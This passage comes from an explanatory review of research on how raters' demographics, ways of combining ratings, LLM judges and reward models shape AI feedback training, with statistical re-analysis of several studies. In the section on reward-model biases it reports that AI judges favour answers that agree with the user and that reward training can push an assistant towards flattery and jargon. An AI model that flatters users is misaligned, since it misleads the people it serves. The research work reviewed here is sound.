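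The effect for Black raters on sensitivity is 0.459, and e^0.459 is 1.58, which gives the "58% higher" figure. If a White rater has a 50% chance of agreeing that an answer is sensitive, the odds are 1 to 1. For an otherwise similar Black rater, the odds are 1.58 to 1, or a 61% chance. All seven statistically significant group differences are listed below, converted in the same way.

| Quality | Raters | Compared with | Odds ratio | A 50% chance of "agree" becomes |
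|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Black | White | 1.58 | 61% |
| Sensitivity | Conservative | Liberal | 1.28 | 56% |
| Emotional awareness | Black | White | 1.44 | 59% |
| Emotional awareness | Conservative | Liberal | 1.27 | 56% |
| Helpfulness | Aged 51–60 | Aged 18–30 | 0.59 | 37% |
| Toxicity | Men | Women | 0.82 | 45% |
| Stereotypical bias | Men | Women | 0.79 | 44% |

Differences of 5 to 13 percentage points are worth knowing about, but they are much less dramatic than the headline figures. Some may also be due to chance. The five regressions contain 70 group effects, so three or four would look significant at the usual 5% level by chance alone. After a strict correction for this, the two results for conservatives would no longer be significant, but three effects would be: Black raters on sensitivity, men on stereotypical bias, and raters aged 51–60 on helpfulness.

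Raters in their forties and those over 60 did not differ significantly from the youngest on helpfulness, so helpfulness ratings don't simply fall with age. The sample had 94 people aged 51–60 but only 46 over 60, too few to say whether the drop in helpfulness ratings stops at 60. Americans and Germans did not differ significantly on any of the five qualities.

### Disagreement within groups

Raters gave different scores to the same answer in 85.3% of cases. That sounds like deep conflict, but the measure counts "agree" against "strongly agree" as a disagreement, and an answer had 3.1 raters on average. Suppose three people each pick a certain score half the time and the scores just above and below it a quarter of the time each. They would all match with a probability of

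0.5³ + 0.25³ + 0.25³ = 16%,

and so "disagree" on 84% of answers, although none of them ever strays more than one point from the same middle score.

Krippendorff's alpha is more informative here because it corrects for agreement by chance. For toxicity, it was 0.35 among White raters, 0.44 among Black raters, 0.39 among liberals, 0.33 among conservatives, and 0.38 among men and among women. People who shared an ethnicity, political leaning or gender agreed with each other only modestly, so a model trained on "Black feedback" or "conservative feedback" learns from raters who disagree among themselves.

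### Different preferences or a different use of the scale?

A group can give higher scores because it likes different answers, or because it ranks the answers as other groups do but more readily chooses "agree". The regression can't separate these explanations because it estimates a single shift for all of a group's ratings.

Black raters did not agree more often that answers were toxic or stereotyped (odds ratios of 1.02 and 1.00), so the simplest version of the second explanation, that they agree more readily with any statement, does not fit. However, *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments* (2023) reports that Black raters in the POPQUORN dataset averaged higher than White raters on both offensiveness (2.10 against 1.87) and politeness (3.40 against 3.30), which looks more like a general use of higher numbers. But the two tasks used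 different texts and different people. Ali and colleagues also screened out participants who gave the same rating on all five qualities, which would have removed those who agreed most indiscriminately.

A narrower version remains possible. Black raters may have a lower bar for the words "sensitive" and "emotionally aware" in particular, while ordering the answers just as White raters do. Statisticians have a standard way to pull these apart. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, apply it to ratings of hateful comments:

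log odds of a score over the one below it = hatefulness of the text − difficulty of the question − severity of the rater − threshold for that step

A rater's severity shifts the scores of every text by the same amount, so it measures how strict the rater is overall. If some raters are also unexpectedly harsh on one kind of text, an extra term for the combination of rater and text captures this. Ali and colleagues' data would allow a similar test. Conservatives' extra points should go mostly to the answers written in the voice of a Republican voter if politics changes taste, but should be spread over all five kinds of answer if conservatives are just more lenient overall. The published regression has no term for the combination of a rater's politics and the kind of answer.

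Evidence from images suggests that both explanations hold for some groups. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, used a dataset in which crowdworkers scored AI-generated images from 0 (not harmful) to 4 (completely harmful) and trained experts labelled the same images safe or unsafe. For each demographic group, they tested whether its scores separated unsafe images from safe ones, and whether each step up the scale came with a higher chance that the experts had labelled the image unsafe.

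Latinx and East Asian raters did about as well as others on the first measure but worst on the second. Among East Asian raters, for instance, going from a score of 1 to a score of 3 did not consistently raise the chance of an expert "unsafe" label. They could tell bad images from harmless ones, but their middle scores matched the experts' labels less closely. When Mishra and colleagues compared raters with the rest of the crowd instead of the experts, Black raters scored lowest on both measures, which they had not done in the expert comparison. This seems to reflect a difference in what people see as harmful, which would have looked like error if the majority's view were the standard.

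### Training on one group's ratings

Ali and colleagues trained seven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, all versions whose refusals had been trained out or removed. The models are weak by current standards, and two scored about 24% on a general-knowledge test with four options per question, which is no better than guessing. The researchers trained each model separately on each group's ratings, using DPO, a method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The groups in each comparison supplied equal numbers of ratings.

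GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then scored the trained models' answers, giving toxicity a value from 0 to 1 and emotional awareness either 0 or 1. The researchers combined the seven results into a pooled effect:

pooled effect = Σ (wᵢ × effectᵢ) / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = 1 / (vᵢ + τ²)

Here vᵢ is the uncertainty of model i's result, and τ² is how much the true effect varies between models. More precise results therefore count for more, but no single model dominates.

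- Training on women's rather than men's ratings changed toxicity by −0.035.
- Training on liberals' rather than conservatives' ratings changed emotional awareness by 0.049.
- Training on White rather than Black raters' ratings changed emotional awareness by 0.046.

Because emotional awareness was a yes-or-no score, 0.049 means about five more answers in every hundred that GPT-4o-mini classified as emotionally aware. The gender effect is about a seventh of the toxicity reduction from training on everyone's ratings. The other two effects are each more than half of the 0.083 gain from training on all the emotional-awareness ratings. Nobody trained a model on the sensitivity ratings, so there is no model result to compare with the 58% gap.

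Each comparison used the same models and method, so the shift must come from the ratings, apart from any randomness in training. It is harder to show that the shift comes from the raters' gender, politics or ethnicity.

In the comparison by ethnicity, the 138 Black raters gave at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness, for answers from a pool of 1,761. If the White raters' 690 ratings were drawn at random, only about a third of the answers in one training set would also appear in the other, so the sets would differ in which answers were rated as well as in who rated them. Most of the Black raters were probably American, so comparing them with White raters from both countries would also partly compare Americans with Germans. The regression adjusts for country, age and politics, but the paper describes the training sets as matched only in size.

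The small p-values (0.001 for ethnicity, 0.002 for gender and 0.010 for politics) don't show that the differences would recur with new raters, because all seven models learned from the same two sets of ratings. Their agreement shows only that those two sets push models in different directions. Another 138 Black raters and another batch of White raters might not push them the same way. A simple control would be to split the White raters at random into two halves, train models on each half and measure the difference between them. If that difference were often 0.04, a gap of 0.046 between ethnic groups would be weak evidence that the groups differ.

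### How scores became pairs

DPO needs a better and a worse answer to the same prompt, but Ali and colleagues' raters scored answers one at a time. The researchers labeled the answer that participants rated higher on the quality in question as accepted and the lower-rated one as rejected.

A shift that changes all of a group's ratings by the same amount disappears at this step, as with graduates' lower politeness scores. If the groups differed only in this way, the two trained models would be alike.

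But differences in how groups use the scale can affect the models in other ways. If Black raters gave two answers to the same prompt a 5 each, the pair would be a tie, and a model could learn nothing from it. A group that rates generously gives the top score more often, so it may supply fewer usable pairs, and a model trained on fewer pairs changes less. Consistent with this, Black and conservative raters gave the answers higher marks for emotional awareness, and the models trained on their ratings scored lower on it. The models may have scored lower because these raters want something else from an answer, or because their ratings differed less from one answer to another. Comparing the number of usable pairs from each group would help to decide between these explanations.

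Many pairs probably also compare scores from different raters, because each participant saw only five of the 1,761 answers and would rarely have scored two answers to the same prompt. If a strict rater gives the better answer a 3 and a lenient one gives the worse answer a 4, the model learns to prefer the worse answer. Asking each person to choose between two answers, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2022, avoids this problem.

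### GPT-4o-mini as the judge

In these results, GPT-4o-mini judged which answers were "more emotionally aware". Two human experts checked 50 of the answers and agreed with it 85% of the time on average. With only 50 answers, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 75% to 95%. Random mistakes would mostly make differences between models harder to see. A consistent preference for one style of answer is more worrying, because it could create a false difference.

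If GPT-4o-mini scores emotional awareness by standards closer to White liberals' than to Black or conservative raters', that alone will raise the scores of models trained on White and liberal feedback. Black raters might well prefer the model trained on Black raters' feedback. Ali and colleagues did not test this by having Black and White raters compare answers from the models trained on each group's feedback, without knowing which model wrote which answer.

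Two other studies, neither about emotional awareness, give some reason to take this seriously but little basis for predicting the direction. *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (2024) compared language models' offensiveness labels with people's in five datasets. Most of the demographic leanings it found in one dataset did not recur in the others, but closer agreement with White raters was one that did. Brown and colleagues found that models agreed more with White raters on offensiveness and politeness, and more with non-White raters on one set of toxic comments.

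A language model used to judge toxicity can have its own threshold for what counts as toxic. Sachdeva and Boudol placed nine language models on the same scale as human raters of hateful comments, and all nine flagged hatefulness more readily than the median person. GPT-4o-mini was not among the nine. The effect of a low threshold applied evenly would largely cancel out when a judge compares two models. But the nine models' thresholds also varied with the target of the comment. They flagged comments about Muslims more readily than expected and, in general, comments about gay people less readily. The effect of such uneven thresholds does not cancel out if the two trained models being compared write about different things.

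The judge, GPT-4o-mini, also may not distinguish the qualities well. Models trained only on toxicity ratings gained 0.068 on emotional awareness, not significantly less than the 0.083 gained by models trained on emotional awareness ratings. Much of the increase in GPT-4o-mini's scores may have come simply from the models no longer being abusive.

### Keeping, averaging or discarding disagreement

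Changing how the ratings were combined had a larger effect than changing which group's ratings were used. Ali and colleagues trained models on the toxicity ratings, using five different rules for combining them, and compared each model with the untrained version.

| Rule for combining ratings | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings of each answer | −0.229 |
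| Majority vote, with ties broken at random | −0.158 |
| Use one rater's score | −0.146 |
| Keep only answers with full consensus | −0.039 |

Keeping all the ratings reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did, and about six times as much as requiring full consensus. The researchers conclude that disagreement among raters is informative and that majority voting suppresses minority perspectives.

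One explanation for the consensus result is that the model had less training data. If raters disagreed on about 85% of answers, only about 260 of the 1,761 were left to train on, compared with 5,475 ratings when the researchers kept everything. A model trained on a twentieth of the data would probably improve less, whatever the disagreement meant. A fair test would train a model on a random sample of the full set that is the same size as the consensus set.

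Majority voting loses less data but still does badly, probably because there were so few raters. When two raters disagree, or three raters give three different scores, there is no majority and one of their scores is picked at random. If three raters score an answer's toxicity 1, 2 and 5, the result could be any of the three, while the average is 2.7, which rounds to 3. With two or three raters on a five-point scale, voting is often little better than picking one rater, and the two rules gave nearly the same results.

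Averaging did about as well as keeping every rating, which counts against the researchers' interpretation. An average uses every person's score but hides the disagreement, since 3, 3 and 3 gives the same result as 1, 3 and 5. If the models had learned something from the disagreement itself, averaging should have done worse by more than 0.013. The experiment supports using all the ratings one has paid for and is a good argument against majority votes among very few people. It is weak evidence that minority views in particular made the models less toxic. The size of the reductions also depends on how toxic the models were at the start, and models with their safeguards removed start with a lot of toxicity.

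The length of the scale mattered less. Training on five-point ratings cut toxicity by 0.242, three-point ratings by 0.225 and two-point ratings by 0.198, so the reduction was 22% larger with five points than with two. Participants used only the five-point scale. The researchers merged those ratings afterwards to create the shorter scales, and for the two-point version they excluded everyone who had answered "neutral". The comparison therefore measures what is lost when a company simplifies ratings it already has. People who have only two options from the start may think harder about borderline answers, or may guess. The two-point scale also applied to one answer at a time ("toxic" or "not toxic"), so its weaker result is not evidence against asking raters to choose between two answers.

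## Cultural fit across countries and dialects: the Community Alignment dataset

Ali and colleagues' raters judged answers written from deliberately different viewpoints, but companies more often collect ratings on a model's default answers. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) argue in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that default answers express such similar values that raters cannot show a preference for any others. The team, mostly at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people, tested 21 models and then built a public dataset, Community Alignment, from deliberately varied answers.

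### What people in five countries chose

The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, matching each sample to the country's population by age, gender, education and region. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as a wedding toast or tips on productivity, and picked one of four short answers. One was the default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3. The researchers chose the other three to represent the two ends of a value dimension and a balance between them.

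About 70% of the requests used two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey:

- Traditional versus secular-rational values: religion, family ties, authority and national pride at one end, reason and openness to social change at the other.
- Survival versus self-expression values: economic and physical security at one end, individual autonomy, tolerance and a say in decisions at the other.

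The remaining requests contrasted individualism with collectivism, or traditional with progressive gender roles.

The two main dimensions ran from traditional (0) to secular-rational (1) values and from survival (0) to self-expression (1) values, with balanced answers scoring 0.5. People's average scores centred on 0.5 and spread widely around it in all five countries, with little difference between them. When answering the same requests in English, nearly all the models fell on the secular-rational and self-expression side. This lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

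Zhang and colleagues report that the models' answers match only 41% of human preferences. They used the lowest model score on each dimension as a threshold and counted the people who met both thresholds. The figure therefore doesn't measure how many people the models satisfy, and chance may explain much of it. The main analysis leaves out every case where someone picked the default answer, as Americans did 61% of the time. If the requests were split evenly between the two dimensions, a typical American's score on each is based on about three choices. If everyone had picked at random among the three remaining answers, and the lowest model scores were at the balanced midpoint, between 37% and 40% of people would still have met both thresholds.

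So the models' lean is well supported, but there is less evidence that people's preferences vary as widely as their choices suggest. Comparing each person's choices on half the requests with their choices on the other half would show how much of the variation reflects stable preferences.

The choices left out of the main analysis differ by country. Italians picked the default answer 53% of the time, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Americans may like Llama's usual style more. Translation could also have made the default answer worse in some languages, and careless answering moves any group's rate towards 25%.

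The similarity between countries probably depends on the subject. Zhang and colleagues suggest that everyday requests reveal little about national values. In *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), a simple program used a person's answers to a values survey to predict which of five countries they came from, with 89% accuracy. Those countries included Japan and Zimbabwe, and the program could combine dozens of answers from each person.

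### Why similar answers hide preferences

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, while others would like a secular one about how healing takes time. If both candidate answers are secular, a religious rater has to choose on other grounds, perhaps length or warmth, and the reward model learns about those instead. Recruiting more religious raters wouldn't reveal whether they prefer the spiritual answer, because the comparisons don't include one.

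Most preference datasets draw each candidate answer independently. With four independent answers to an everyday request, the chance that at least one expressed traditional values averaged 15% across models, and for survival values it averaged 30%. As a simplification, suppose every answer has the same 4% chance of being traditional. Four answers then include a traditional one

1 − 0.96⁴ = 15%

of the time, which matches the measured average. If raters see only two answers, the chance of getting one traditional and one non-traditional answer is

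2 × 0.04 × 0.96 = 7.7%.

Out of 1,000 comparisons, only about 77 would say anything about this preference.

The remedy is negatively correlated sampling, which means generating the answers together so that each answer makes others of the same kind less likely. In practice, the model gets a short instruction to write several responses "that represent diverse values". In the two-answer example, once the model has written the secular reply about healing, it is more likely to write the spiritual one. With four answers, the chance of including one that reflects traditional values rose from 15% to 60%, and the chance of including one that reflects survival values rose from 30% to 53%.

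Spreading traditional answers more evenly across sets probably can't explain the rise by itself. If each answer is traditional 4% of the time, a set of four will include a traditional answer at most 16% of the time, even if no set has more than one. The instruction must also have made traditional answers more common.

### The gain in training, and the dataset

To measure the effect on training, Zhang and colleagues created three sets of candidate answers to the prompts from PRISM. GPT-4o played a rater who always prefers one value. The researchers then trained a small Llama model on GPT-4o's choices, first by having it imitate the chosen answers and then with DPO. The table shows how often the trained model expressed the value better than the original model did, so 50% means that training had no effect.

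| Value to be learned | One model, independent answers | 21 models, independent answers (PRISM's own) | One model, negatively correlated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |

Adding 20 more models helped much less than changing the instruction. The improvement did not hold across all methods, although the paper says it did. When the researchers showed the same Llama model ten example choices instead of training it, the win rate for survival values was 43% with the varied answers and 49% with PRISM's.

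GPT-4o also judged the results, and no human rated the trained models. The experiment shows that a model can learn a value when a perfectly consistent rater has the right options to choose from. Real people weigh values against clarity, length and other qualities, so training on their ratings would probably produce a smaller gain.

Community Alignment applies the method to human raters. It contains 233,319 comparisons, collected in 2025 from 3,603 people in the same five countries, and 66% are in languages other than English. At least ten people rated the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see where raters disagree about the same answers. The median rater made 67 comparisons, versus 19 in PRISM.

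Education was the hardest characteristic to balance. Among the American raters, 77% had at least finished a degree or other post-secondary course, and 8% had no more than secondary schooling. In India the figures were 82% and 15%. All raters needed some English to read the instructions and explain their choices. The "balanced" subsets balance age, gender and ethnicity but not education. Zhang and colleagues report these education figures but do not compare the choices of more and less educated people, either in this dataset or in the YouGov survey.

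*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reuses the ratings to test whether the American raters favoured answers that agreed with the user. When the user had a fact wrong, raters preferred the more agreeable answer in 29.3% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 19.2%. When users held a contested view of themselves, the pattern reversed, at 20.2% and 34.5%. The first result covers 375 pairs, which probably come from only 125 choices among four answers, so either gap could be due to chance.

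### Insiders and outsiders as judges of culture

Varied answers are only useful if raters can tell which one fits a culture. Few researchers have compared how people from a culture and outsiders judge the same texts. Saha, Pandey and colleagues (2025) came close in *Reading between the Lines*, but they used book reviews instead of chatbot answers. Fifty people from India, Mexico and the US marked whatever they did not understand in 57 English-language reviews of Indian, Ethiopian and American books. GPT-4o then sorted the marked passages into cultural and other difficulties.

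Indian readers marked a cultural difficulty in 48% of their readings of reviews of American books and 34% of those of Indian books. For Americans, the figures were 41% for Indian books and 33% for American ones. Both groups therefore had difficulty 8 to 14 percentage points less often with books from their own country, but still about a third of the time. One reader can't represent a whole country, since the Americans agreed less with each other about which reviews were hard than they did with the Indians and Mexicans. However, only eight of the readers were Indian, and the researchers had selected reviews likely to contain unfamiliar references.

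Raters from outside a culture can check some answers by looking them up. In *Multilingual Prompting for Improving LLM Generation Diversity* (2025), 84 people in the US judged whether names that a model had produced in Chinese were reasonable answers to questions, with instructions to check on Google or Wikipedia. A search can confirm that a person exists and fits the question, but it is much less help in deciding whether a condolence message sounds cold.

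Insiders also agree less about cultural fit than about facts. In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025), annotators agreed 81% of the time on whether an answer was factually wrong for a culture, but 72% of the time on whether it was culturally appropriate. *JuICE* (2026) deals with this by having native speakers mark cultural errors in model answers and a second native speaker review each one. Its 44 native speakers were from the US, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh, and each had spent at least half their life in the country concerned.

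AI judges used in place of human raters can score cultural fit too high. *DIWALI* (2025) reports that two AI judges scored texts adapted for Indian readers about 0.5 to 2.5 points higher on cultural relevance than Indian evaluators did. The paper suggests that the AI judges gave too much credit for swapping in local names.

The question insiders are asked also matters. *Cultural Authenticity* (2026) proposes judging answers by whether they emphasise what a country's residents consider important, which is a different test from factual accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues asked 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan which of two answers was more typical of values commonly held in their country. One answer came from a model trained on artificial preference data that the researchers had generated from the values survey. Its probability of being chosen over the untrained model's answer was 72% in India,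 71% in Japan and 58% in Brazil, though the result in Brazil could be due to chance.

Its chance against a model trained on Community Alignment was 62% in India and 52% in Brazil. This doesn't show that the Community Alignment ratings are worse, because Zhang and colleagues asked raters for their personal opinion, and a young Indian may recognise an answer as typically Indian without wanting it. Agarwal and colleagues also picked the 36 prompts on which the two models differed most, so the gap on ordinary prompts is probably smaller.

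### Chatbots that imitate African American English

Dialect shows especially clearly that recognising a culture is different from wanting a machine to imitate it. Many Black Americans speak African American English, a variety of English with its own grammar. In *Finding A Voice*, Finch, Paek and colleagues (2025) had three models rewrite a chatbot's side of 100 conversations in light, medium or heavy dialect while keeping the content the same. Twelve university students who speak the dialect daily rated these versions and one in standard English.

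The standard version scored best on trustworthiness, warmth and suitability for the chatbot's role, and the light dialect version came close behind. Ratings fell as the dialect grew heavier. On average, the students found none of the versions offensive, though heavy dialect came closest. Several commented that the chatbots sounded like a young Black man, although the instructions specified a middle-aged woman.

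These averages hide a lot of disagreement. Agreement between raters ranged from 0.11 to 0.36 depending on the quality being rated, and students who already liked the idea of such chatbots gave noticeably different ratings from those who disliked it. The rating screen labelled the two versions "AAVE Chatbot" and "Original Chatbot" (AAVE is another name for the dialect), so those opinions could influence raters before they read the answers. A company that pooled the ratings would train its assistant to use standard English with everyone, including people who would have welcomed the dialect.

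Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025), in *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, found a more favorable reaction to models' imitation of African American English itself. In their study, 228 Black American annotators judged continuations of interviews and social media posts without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The annotators rated the models' dialect about as authentic as transcripts of real speech, and neither mocking nor offensive.

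The two results are compatible, because people can find an imitation of a dialect accurate and still not want a chatbot to use it. The annotators were judging how a speaker's own words might continue, while the students were imagining a chatbot talking to them as a doctor or teacher. In a separate survey of 104 Black Americans, Sandoval and colleagues found that respondents preferred mainstream English in formal settings, were more open to dialect in casual ones, and generally wanted to choose for themselves. Finch and colleagues also suggest making dialect an option.

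### What a study of 57 people could detect

*Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses* (Candello, Azmat et al., 2025) appears to offer evidence that raters' backgrounds matter little. In the study, 57 employees of one multinational company chose between a harmful or biased answer and a version that a second model had rewritten to be safer. They chose the safer version 66.8% of the time, and neither location nor first language had a significant overall effect.

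The groups did differ a little. Participants in the Americas chose the safer version in 68.6% of 408 choices, and those elsewhere in 64.1% of 276. For a study to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% level, the true gap must be at least about

2.8 × √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

where p is the overall share and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of choices in the two groups. Here that is 10 percentage points. Each person made 12 choices, so POPQUORN's problem of repeated ratings arises here too. If 10% of the variation comes from lasting differences between people, the same correction raises the smallest detectable gap to 15 points. The gaps between groups that Ali and colleagues found in the US and Germany were 5 to 13 points, so this study would probably have missed most of them.

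The paper did find significant effects of both location and first language on the questions about fairness. It reports that non-native English speakers' probability of choosing the safer answer was 85% lower than native speakers'. That can't be right, because 88% of all choices on these questions were for the safer answer. If the figure refers to odds, native speakers chose the safer answer roughly 96% of the time and non-native speakers 77%, so both groups mostly preferred it. There were only three fairness examples, and one about marriage stood out, so the effect may not extend to other subjects. Raters who work for the same company may also be more alike than people in their countries generally are.

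### compar:IA: French votes without rater profiles

Much larger collections exist, but they can't be used to compare groups unless they record who voted. The French government runs a public website, compar:IA, where anyone can type a request and vote between two unnamed models. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the site collected over 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes between October 2024 and February 2026. About 89% of the data is in French, compared with 1.5% of LMSYS Chat-1M, a widely used collection of chatbot conversations.

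Community Alignment's ready-made prompts were written in English and then translated. On compar:IA, people write their own, and fewer than 6% of queries use the site's suggestions. The votes can therefore reflect matters that translated prompts may miss, such as whether a reply should address the user as *tu* or the more formal *vous*. However, the models that Zhang and colleagues tested leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values in French too, so voters comparing two of them may still have little choice of values.

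The site requires no account and records no age, profession, education or region, so a vote from a pupil in Lyon can't be distinguished from one from a pensioner in Dakar. Schools and universities use the site heavily, and its operators expect more than 1.5 million students to use it in 2026 through a national digital-skills programme. If students come to dominate the voting, nobody will be able to reweight the results. Termignon and colleagues chose not to require accounts or collect these details, to protect privacy and make taking part easy. They are considering optional questions about broad user categories and familiarity with AI.

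## Whose views trained assistants reflect, and who gets worse answers

Ratings show which answers people prefer, but not whether the assistants that companies train reflect those preferences. One way to check is to give a model an opinion survey and see which people gave the most similar answers. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) did this with nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. Its main finding was that training on human feedback moved models towards the views of liberal, educated and wealthy Americans. The models are long obsolete, but researchers still use the survey questions and argue over the finding.

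### Matching a model's answers to those of survey groups

The 1,498 questions came from 15 polls by Pew Research, an American polling organisation. Most offered answers in a natural order, such as from "a great deal" to "not at all". For each question, the researchers recorded the probability that the model gave to each answer and compared it with the share of people in each of 60 US groups who had picked that answer:

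match = average over all questions of [1 − distance / (number of options − 1)]

The distance is the average number of steps responses would have to move along the list to turn one set of answers into the other. If everyone in a group says "a great deal" and the model puts all its probability on the next of four options, the distance is 1, and the match on that question is 1 − 1/3 = 0.67.

In the table, OpenAI had trained davinci only on internet text and the other three models on human feedback as well.

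| Group | davinci | text-davinci-001 | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.716 | 0.758 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.710 | 0.764 | 0.708 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.707 | 0.748 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.716 | 0.763 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.715 | 0.767 | 0.721 |

Davinci matched the poorest group better than the richest by 0.024, while text-davinci-003 matched the richest better by 0.016. Text-davinci-003 matched every group in the table less well than davinci did, and its match fell more for poor people than for rich ones. The gaps between rich and poor are small next to this overall drop. Santurkar and colleagues report a similar change by education, with the feedback-trained OpenAI models closest to well-educated people. Training on feedback does not always cause this shift, since AI21's feedback-trained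 model still matched the poorest group best (0.813 against 0.790 for the richest).

The overall drop occurred because text-davinci-003 put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer to most questions, while real groups are divided. For example, it gave Joe Biden, then the US president, an approval rating above 99%.

Santurkar and colleagues noticed that the groups whose views the models matched best resembled the raters in OpenAI's InstructGPT survey, who mostly had degrees, but they cautioned that this does not show where the models' opinions came from. That survey was small and had no income figures, so it can't link the income result to the raters. The differences between the models could also come from other changes OpenAI made, including training on written example answers.

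### Random answers can look like a group's opinion

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) offered a different explanation in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*. They gave 43 models questions from a US census survey and found that the models favoured whichever answer was labelled "A". After they shuffled the answers and averaged the results, models trained only on internet text gave nearly equal probability to every option, whatever the question.

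A model that answers at random will best match the people whose answers are most evenly spread. Suppose one group splits 50–50 on a yes-or-no question and another splits 90–10 in favour of "yes". A model that answers at random, giving "yes" half the time, has a match score of 1.00 with the first group and 0.60 with the second. For a model that answers "yes" 99% of the time, the scores are 0.51 and 0.91. The closest match changes from the first group to the second, even though the first model's answers didn't reflect an opinion.

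In the Pew polls, people on low incomes, moderates, Protestants and Catholics spread their answers more evenly across the options than other groups in their categories, and these were the groups that the untuned models had seemed to represent. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that the shift towards richer and more educated people could also be an artefact. Santurkar and colleagues had also shuffled the order of the answer options and reported that their results held. But shuffling only removes the effect of a model's preference for particular answer letters, and a model that answered at random would still look most like an evenly divided group.

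Studies of newer models support the political part of the finding. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) reports that, on almost the same set of questions, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 for matching Democrats and 0.662 for matching Republicans. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compares three open models with their instruction-tuned versions on a US election survey. With tuning, the share of conservative answers fell from 37% to 20% for Falcon 3, from 26% to 17% for Llama 3.1 70B and from 46% to 20% for Qwen 2.5 7B. Qwen's 46% is close to the 50% expected from random answers, so tuning partly replaced random answers with consistent ones, but randomness can't explain why all three models became less conservative.

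The pattern by income and education is much less certain. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) tested seven open reward models on 493 of the Pew questions. The models best matched the views of people with less formal education and people from the American South, and people earning under $30,000 ranked consistently high for agreement with the models. Santurkar and colleagues found the opposite for OpenAI's later models. The seven models ranked the income groups in much the same order (an average correlation of 0.91), but their rankings by education were less alike (0.42).

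This test used reward models rather than assistants, so it doesn't directly repeat the earlier one. Elle also had to convert each model's rewards into probabilities. If a model gives all the options similar rewards, the probabilities are nearly equal, and the model will again look closest to evenly divided groups. So neither result is good evidence that feedback training favours the opinions of a particular social class.

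### How reward models exaggerate raters' tastes

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature: length, lists, jargon, agreement with the user or vagueness. Each feature had 100 questions. A language model rewrote an answer to add more of the feature, then rewrote that version to remove it, so both answers in a pair had traces of machine rewriting. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with the choices of four reward models and three AI judges.

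The reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the jargon pairs and more than half of the vagueness pairs, mostly because they scored the more technical or vaguer answer higher. They disagreed on only about 15% of the list pairs, since people liked lists too. They also favored agreement with the user about as strongly as people did. The AI judges, however, chose the more agreeable answer 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. A company that replaces human raters with AI judges could therefore end up with a chatbot that flatters users more.

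To see how a mild taste can become a strong one, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. When only one answer in a pair contained jargon, that answer won 54.4% of the time. When only one used lists, it won 65.5% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model that learned the first rate exactly would give jargon a lead of

log(0.544 / 0.456) = 0.18.

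This lead is small, but it puts the answer with jargon ahead every time two answers are otherwise equal. The study counts any lead as a preference, so the exaggeration looks larger than the difference in reward. Reinforcement learning can then produce the exaggeration in the assistant's own answers. With the penalty β at 0.1, an assistant that began by writing both versions equally often could end up writing the jargon version about 85% of the time.

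The researchers then trained the reward models further on pairs in which the exaggerated version lost, and the models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Better data can therefore weaken these biases, but this doesn't show that human raters caused them. A reward model starts out as a language model and may already favour some kinds of text.

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) controlled the opinions in the training data. They took survey questions on which two groups gave different majority answers, including 156 that divided people by education. For each pair of groups, they built 11 training sets, raising the share of examples with the first group's answer from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. They trained three open models on each set, using several combinations of methods.

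Every combination of training methods, including imitation of example answers without preference training, exaggerated the larger group's share on questions in the training data. DPO exaggerated it strongly, and combinations that ended in a form of reinforcement learning exaggerated it least. On questions outside the training data, the models still leaned towards the larger group, but less strongly. When the models reasoned before answering, their lean stayed close to the larger group's share of the data.

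This is good evidence that training can enlarge an imbalance. But the training sets were more one-sided than real ratings because Liu and colleagues used only each group's majority answer, so a group that split 55–45 on a question counted as unanimous.

### Reward models and African American English

Reward models can also score the same content differently depending on its dialect. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) took 1,843 prompts from a standard test of reward models, each with a better and a worse answer. They converted the texts into African American English with a program that changes grammar and respells words to reflect pronunciation, then scored both versions with 17 reward models.

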